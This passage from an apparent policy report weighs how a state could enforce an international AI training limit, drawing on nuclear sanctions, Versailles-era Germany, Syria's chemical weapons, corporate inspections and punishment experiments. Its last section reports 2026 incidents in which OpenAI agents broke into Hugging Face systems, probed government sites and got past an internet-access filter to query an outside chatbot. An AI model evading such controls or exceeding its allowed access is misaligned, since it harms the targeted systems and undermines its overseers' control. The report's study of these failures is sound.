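Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the reviewers, objected to Miller's account of deterrence. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, shortly before the American laws, so some of the effect Miller attributed to the laws might have come from the treaty. Miller replied that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976, after the treaty took effect but before the laws existed. His models also show separate effects for joining the treaty and relying on the United States. He conceded that six years is too short to settle the matter.

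Julia Macdonald noted that nuclear exporters began coordinating their controls at about the same time. Miller answered that export controls should have restrained every country, but only those aligned with the United States stopped starting programmes. Macdonald also found little direct evidence of what the threatened governments were thinking, which Miller mostly inferred from their behaviour. Miller accepted this criticism and attributed the gap to a lack of declassified documents.

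Jayita Sarkar doubted that the policy was as firm as Miller suggests. Presidents waived or ignored the rules for India and Pakistan, among others, and she argued that the United States was too weak economically in the 1970s to hurt its allies much. Miller replied that Washington used sanctions far more often after 1964 than before, and that it did stop South Korea and Taiwan. On balance, his finding holds up fairly well for countries that depended on the United States. That is a large group, but it does not include most of the countries that worried Washington.

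The same limit matters for AI. South Korea, Britain or the United Arab Emirates would have much to lose by angering the supplier of their chips. China would have less to lose, and Miller's theory gives no reason to think anyone could deter the United States. Bell et al. (2023) also credit sanctions with deterring nuclear programmes, but they put American material power first among the reasons for that success. An AI agreement between two near equals would not have that kind of power behind it.

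The 22 cases also concern programmes, not finished weapons. South Africa did dismantle bombs it had built, but Miller counts the sanctions against it from 1975 to 1982 as a failure. Miller's work therefore gives State A some encouragement about third countries, but very little about State B.

### Germany after Versailles

Germany between the wars shows how a violator can back down under pressure and still keep violating. The Versailles Treaty of 1919 limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, heavy artillery, submarines and military aircraft. Allied inspectors could go anywhere in the country at any time. Germany had taken no part in the negotiations, and most Germans considered the terms illegitimate.

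Threats of occupation led Germany to reverse course in some cases, according to Koch and colleagues. In the summer of 1920 the Allies threatened to occupy German territory unless the army shrank, and Germany quickly met most of their demands. A similar ultimatum in 1921 got a new German government to comply. Actual occupation was less effective. When French and Belgian troops entered the Ruhr in 1923 over unpaid reparations, Germany refused to admit inspectors from those countries for most of the year.

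German officers and companies used the same years to prepare for rearmament. The army destroyed nearly all its tanks, but its commander, Hans von Seeckt, reportedly saw an advantage in this, because a rebuilt German army would have new equipment while Britain and France kept their ageing stocks. The arms maker Krupp designed tanks that it called "tractors" and developed guns at plants in Sweden and the Netherlands, which the treaty had not clearly forbidden. Almost 1,000 German pilots, mechanics and engineers trained at a secret base in the Soviet Union. Few of these activities had much military effect alone, but together they gave Hitler a trained workforce and modern designs to start from.

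The Allies knew about part of this. In December 1924 their inspectors listed several continuing breaches, including a disguised general staff and unconverted arms factories. Britain thought the treaty too harsh and wanted a stable Germany, while France grew tired of pressing for compliance alone. Both hoped that the Locarno agreement of October 1925, which guaranteed Germany's western borders, would make the remaining breaches less important. The Allies withdrew troops from the northern Rhineland in January 1926 and ended the inspections a year later, though most of the breaches were unresolved. The League of Nations took over responsibility but had no inspectors.

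After Hitler came to power in 1933, violations grew quickly, and in March 1935 he openly rejected the arms limits and announced an army of 500,000 men. Britain and France protested, but three months later Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a navy 35 per cent as large as its own, submarines included. German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936, and France would not act without Britain. Historians broadly agree that the German force was weak enough that the French army could have driven it out.

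The Allied response therefore reversed some breaches without preventing new ones. Firmer enforcement might have prevented the new ones, but that can't be proved from this case. Koch and colleagues doubt that anything short of armed conflict could have ended Hitler's rearmament, and they suggest that the threats of occupation that worked in the 1920s may also have fed the resentment he exploited. Austria introduced conscription in April 1936 despite a ban in its own peace treaty, and Hungary and Bulgaria negotiated their way out of similar limits in 1938. These three countries may have learned from Germany's success, or they may have wanted armies because Germany now had a large one.

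State A should take von Seeckt's reasoning into account, because deleting a system leaves State B's researchers free to design a better one. A clause that forbids training in State B but does not cover State B's companies working abroad would repeat the Allies' mistake with Krupp.

### Syria after 2013

Syria gave up far more of its banned weapons than Germany did, but then continued to violate the ban on chemical weapons. After the sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013 and the American threat of air strikes, it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients. The last of these left the country in June 2014, and an American ship neutralised the most dangerous chemicals at sea. By January 2016 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, had confirmed that everything Syria had declared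 was destroyed.

By then Syrian forces were already dropping chlorine from helicopters. Chlorine has many industrial uses, so states may keep it, but the convention forbids using it as a weapon. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW blamed the government for several chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015, and for a sarin attack that killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun on April 4, 2017. Three days later the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base the attack had come from. That November, Russia vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate.

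The American strike did not end the chemical attacks. On April 7, 2018, chlorine killed 43 people in Douma, outside Damascus, and a week later the United States, Britain and France fired about 100 missiles at three sites connected with the chemical programme. Confirmed attacks became rare after that, although the United States accused Syria of another in May 2019. The larger strike may have helped, but the government had also retaken most of the besieged areas around Damascus by mid-2018, so it had less reason to use gas.

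*Nowhere to Hide* (Schneider and Lütkefend, 2019) counted 336 chemical attacks in the Syrian civil war and attributed about 98 per cent of them to the government. Roughly 90 per cent came after August 2013. The disarmament deal still had some value, because most of the later attacks used chlorine, which is much less deadly than sarin, and the government could no longer use the nerve agents it had handed over.

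The remaining penalties were mild. In 2021 the convention's members suspended some of Syria's rights, as Wasil and colleagues note in their review of precedents for AI agreements. By then, OPCW staff had spent years questioning gaps in Syria's declaration, but they began to get answers only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and the new government invited inspectors in. In 2025 the OPCW said that more than 100 sites might have been connected with the programme, far more than Assad had declared.

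A partial disarmament like Syria's would achieve less with AI. Assad could no longer use the nerve agent he handed over, but State B would keep its whole system if it hid a single copy of the weights. If State A removed chips, the result would be closer to Syria's, because State B would lose the use of every chip taken.

It is hard to say what other governments learned from Syria. Assassins used the nerve agent VX to kill Kim Jong-un's half-brother in Malaysia in 2017, and Britain blamed Russia for a nerve-agent attack in Salisbury the following year. Both attacks might have happened even if the United States had bombed Damascus in 2013.

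### Accident, incapacity and deliberate breach

Scholars of international law disagree about whether punishment should be the normal response to a broken treaty. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states usually intend to keep the treaties they sign, because governments negotiate terms they can accept and their officials then follow those terms routinely. They attributed most breaches to ambiguous wording, a government's lack of money or authority to control what happens in its territory, or its need for more time than the treaty allows. They accepted that some breaches are deliberate, but thought these uncommon. In their view, sanctions are costly, rarely used, and do not help a government that cannot comply. They preferred open reporting, discussion of disputed terms and technical help.

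In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom agreed that compliance is generally high and punishment rare, but suspected that this was because most treaties require little more than governments would have done anyway. They called an agreement deep if it requires a large departure from what its members would do without it. The deeper the agreement, the more a member can gain by cheating, and the larger the expected punishment needed to deter it. A record drawn mainly from shallow treaties therefore cannot show that deep ones will survive without enforcement.

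An AI limit is deep in this sense. In Gan's illustration, a country that complies gives up a gain worth more than a quarter of the benefit it gets from the pause. By contrast, a rule that companies must publish their safety tests might require a country to give up almost nothing, and a reminder could be enough to enforce it.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom also better explain a deliberately trained system. Engineers calculate the computing power for a run beforehand, so State B's developer could hardly have exceeded the limit tenfold by mistake. The other account fits better if the developer deceived State B's government, which would be a failure of supervision, or if the agreement limits abilities and the finished model was more capable than anyone had predicted. There could also be honest disputes over whether to count, for example, computing power spent on generating training data.

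State A may be able to tell a deliberate breach from one that State B's government did not know about by making a demand that an honest government could meet at once. If State B suspends the system, reports the run and admits inspectors within a few days, State A can largely follow Chayes and Chayes's advice and help State B supervise its developers. If State B moves chips or denies what the inspectors have found, State A has lost only a few days of the time it has to respond. Punishing every breach immediately would be worse, because a government that discovered a forbidden project on its own territory would have a reason to hide it.

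Downs and his colleagues show why a deep agreement needs punishment, but not that anyone will be able to impose it. If State A can't impose a large enough penalty on a nuclear power, their argument implies that the agreement was too deep to last.

### What inspections and fines do to companies

Research on companies has better designs than research on states, because regulators deal with thousands of firms and sometimes choose at random which to inspect. California's workplace safety agency chose this way in some high-hazard industries. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that the agency had inspected at random with 409 similar, eligible workplaces that it had not inspected. Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent.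 A later study by the same researchers, of a national programme that also assigned inspections randomly, found that an inspection reduced serious injuries at the inspected workplace by about 9 per cent over the next five years.

Penalties can also affect firms that did not receive them. In a study of water pollution by American paper mills, Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that one additional fine cut violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. The effect on other mills was almost as strong as on the fined mill. Warnings and other responses without a fine had no detectable effect. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Matthew Johnson studied a rule under which the federal safety agency issued press releases about penalties above roughly $40,000. He compared cases just above and below that threshold to isolate the effect of the publicity. After a press release, nearby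 workplaces in the same industry had 73 per cent fewer violations, an improvement that would otherwise have taken about 210 inspections.

Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016), in *What Works?*, pooled earlier studies of corporate crime and found that single measures, such as a new law or a penalty, had inconsistent effects. Combinations of measures worked better, and regular inspections with some education for the industry looked promising.

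These results support public findings and visible penalties for AI developers. But a paper mill expects the same regulator to return and can reduce its pollution without giving up its main product. There are only a few frontier developers, and one of them may need to break the limit only once.

A small fine can increase the behaviour it punishes. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a 20-week study of ten day-care centres in Haifa. After four weeks, six centres began to charge parents 10 shekels, then a little under $3, for collecting a child more than ten minutes late. Late collections roughly doubled at those centres, but not at the other four. Lateness stayed at the higher level after the centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week. The paper suggests that parents had felt obliged to the teachers before the fine, and afterwards thought of lateness as a service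 they could buy.

The Haifa experiment was small, but Holmås and colleagues (2010) found a similar effect in Norway, where patients who were ready to leave hospital stayed longer when hospitals could fine local authorities for being slow to take them back. Delays fell, however, after Norway introduced a nationwide charge of 4,000 kroner a day in 2012. Fines therefore do not always backfire, and their size and design probably matter a great deal. The EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent of turnover is closer to a price if a prohibited model can earn several times as much. The Haifa result also suggests that removing a penalty may not restore the restraint that existed before it.

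### Punishment and retaliation in the laboratory

Economists have used public-goods games to study enforcement among equals, which is closer to State A's situation. In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (Fehr and Gächter, 2002), 240 students played in groups of four. Each received 20 units of money per round and could keep them or pay them into a common project, which returned 0.4 units to every member for each unit paid in. Each unit therefore returned 1.6 units to the group but left the contributor 0.6 worse off, so a selfish player would contribute nothing. Without punishment, contributions fell from round to round. When players could spend one unit to take three from another player, contributions rose, even though the groups changed every round and nobody could benefit later from having punished.

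Many experiments have found that punishment raises cooperation. Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange (2011) pooled 187 estimates from experiments with rewards and punishments. Punishment raised cooperation by 0.70 standard deviations on average and rewards by 0.51, a difference that was not statistically significant. Results vary by place, however. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a public goods game with punishment in 16 cities, and average contributions ranged from about 6 units in Athens to 18 in Boston. In several cities, players often punished others who had contributed more than they had themselves, apparently in revenge.

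In a 2008 experiment, Nikos Nikiforakis let punished players retaliate against whoever had punished them, and they did so after about a quarter of punishments. Players became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and the groups ended up with less money than groups that could not punish. Most earlier experiments did not allow retaliation, so they probably overstate what punishment can achieve between countries.

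State B could retaliate with tariffs, cyberattacks or worse. Petrovics (2021), in *The Right Tool*, therefore weighs the inadvertent risks of nuclear coercion as well as its chance of success. An agreement could make retaliation less tempting by having several countries jointly impose the same penalty after inspectors find a violation, so that State B has no obvious single target. However, students playing these games for a few dollars are a weak guide to how governments would behave, and none of the games gave the free rider a growing advantage over the other players.

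### Whether backing down invites the next breach

Even if punishing State B would achieve little, State A may want to do it so that others take future threats seriously. Researchers disagree about how much past enforcement affects whether later threats are believed. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press examined what leaders said in private during several crises, including those before the Second World War. He found that they judged an enemy's threats mainly by its military power and its interests in the dispute at hand, and paid little attention to whether it had backed down before. Even German leaders in 1938 and 1939, who had watched Britain and France give way repeatedly, mostly discussed whether the two countries were strong enough to fight.

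Later statistical studies have found more evidence that reputation matters. *Revisiting Reputation* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo 2015) found that countries that had recently backed down in military disputes were more likely to face new challenges than countries that had stood firm. Timothy Peterson (2013) found that targets of American sanctions threats were less likely to give in if the United States had recently dropped a threat against another country that resisted, and more likely to give in if it had followed through.

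The two kinds of evidence may be compatible. Past behaviour could influence which disputes begin, while power and interests matter most once leaders are in a crisis and have detailed intelligence about each other. Selection may also bias the statistics, because countries that back down may be weaker or care less about the dispute in ways the data miss, and those differences could themselves invite challenges.

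For State A, this makes reputation a reason to carry out threats whose consequences it can bear, but a poor reason to start a war. Peterson's finding is the most relevant because Peterson studied sanctions and measured how other countries react. It suggests that State A's later threats would lose more credibility if it announced a chip embargo and then abandoned it than if it had threatened less from the start. Third countries will also consider whether their own case is similar. If State A tolerates a model 10 per cent over the limit, a government planning a much larger one cannot safely assume the same treatment.

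### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

One AI developer recently stopped work after a failure, resumed, and failed again. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release. OpenAI announced the pause on August 18 and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28.

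On September 20, an agent in another training run got past a filter meant to restrict its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. It then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools such as web browsers, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, 2026) instead linked the September pause to incidents over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

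Both incidents were failures of control rather than decisions to break a rule, so they do not show that the August pause failed to change OpenAI's conduct. If a company cannot reliably contain its agents, a harsher penalty would help only by making it spend more on containment or train less. It is also impossible to know how many incidents there would have been without the first pause.

The pauses are even weaker evidence about enforcement by others. OpenAI decided what to stop, for how long and on what evidence to restart, so it never had to choose between obeying an outside authority and keeping a system it valued. Outside pressure may have played a part, since Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach earlier in September. The suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June was closer to outside enforcement, because the Commerce Department decided when access could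 resume. But Anthropic had not broken an agreed limit, so its compliance does not show how a government or developer would respond if it had deliberately broken one.
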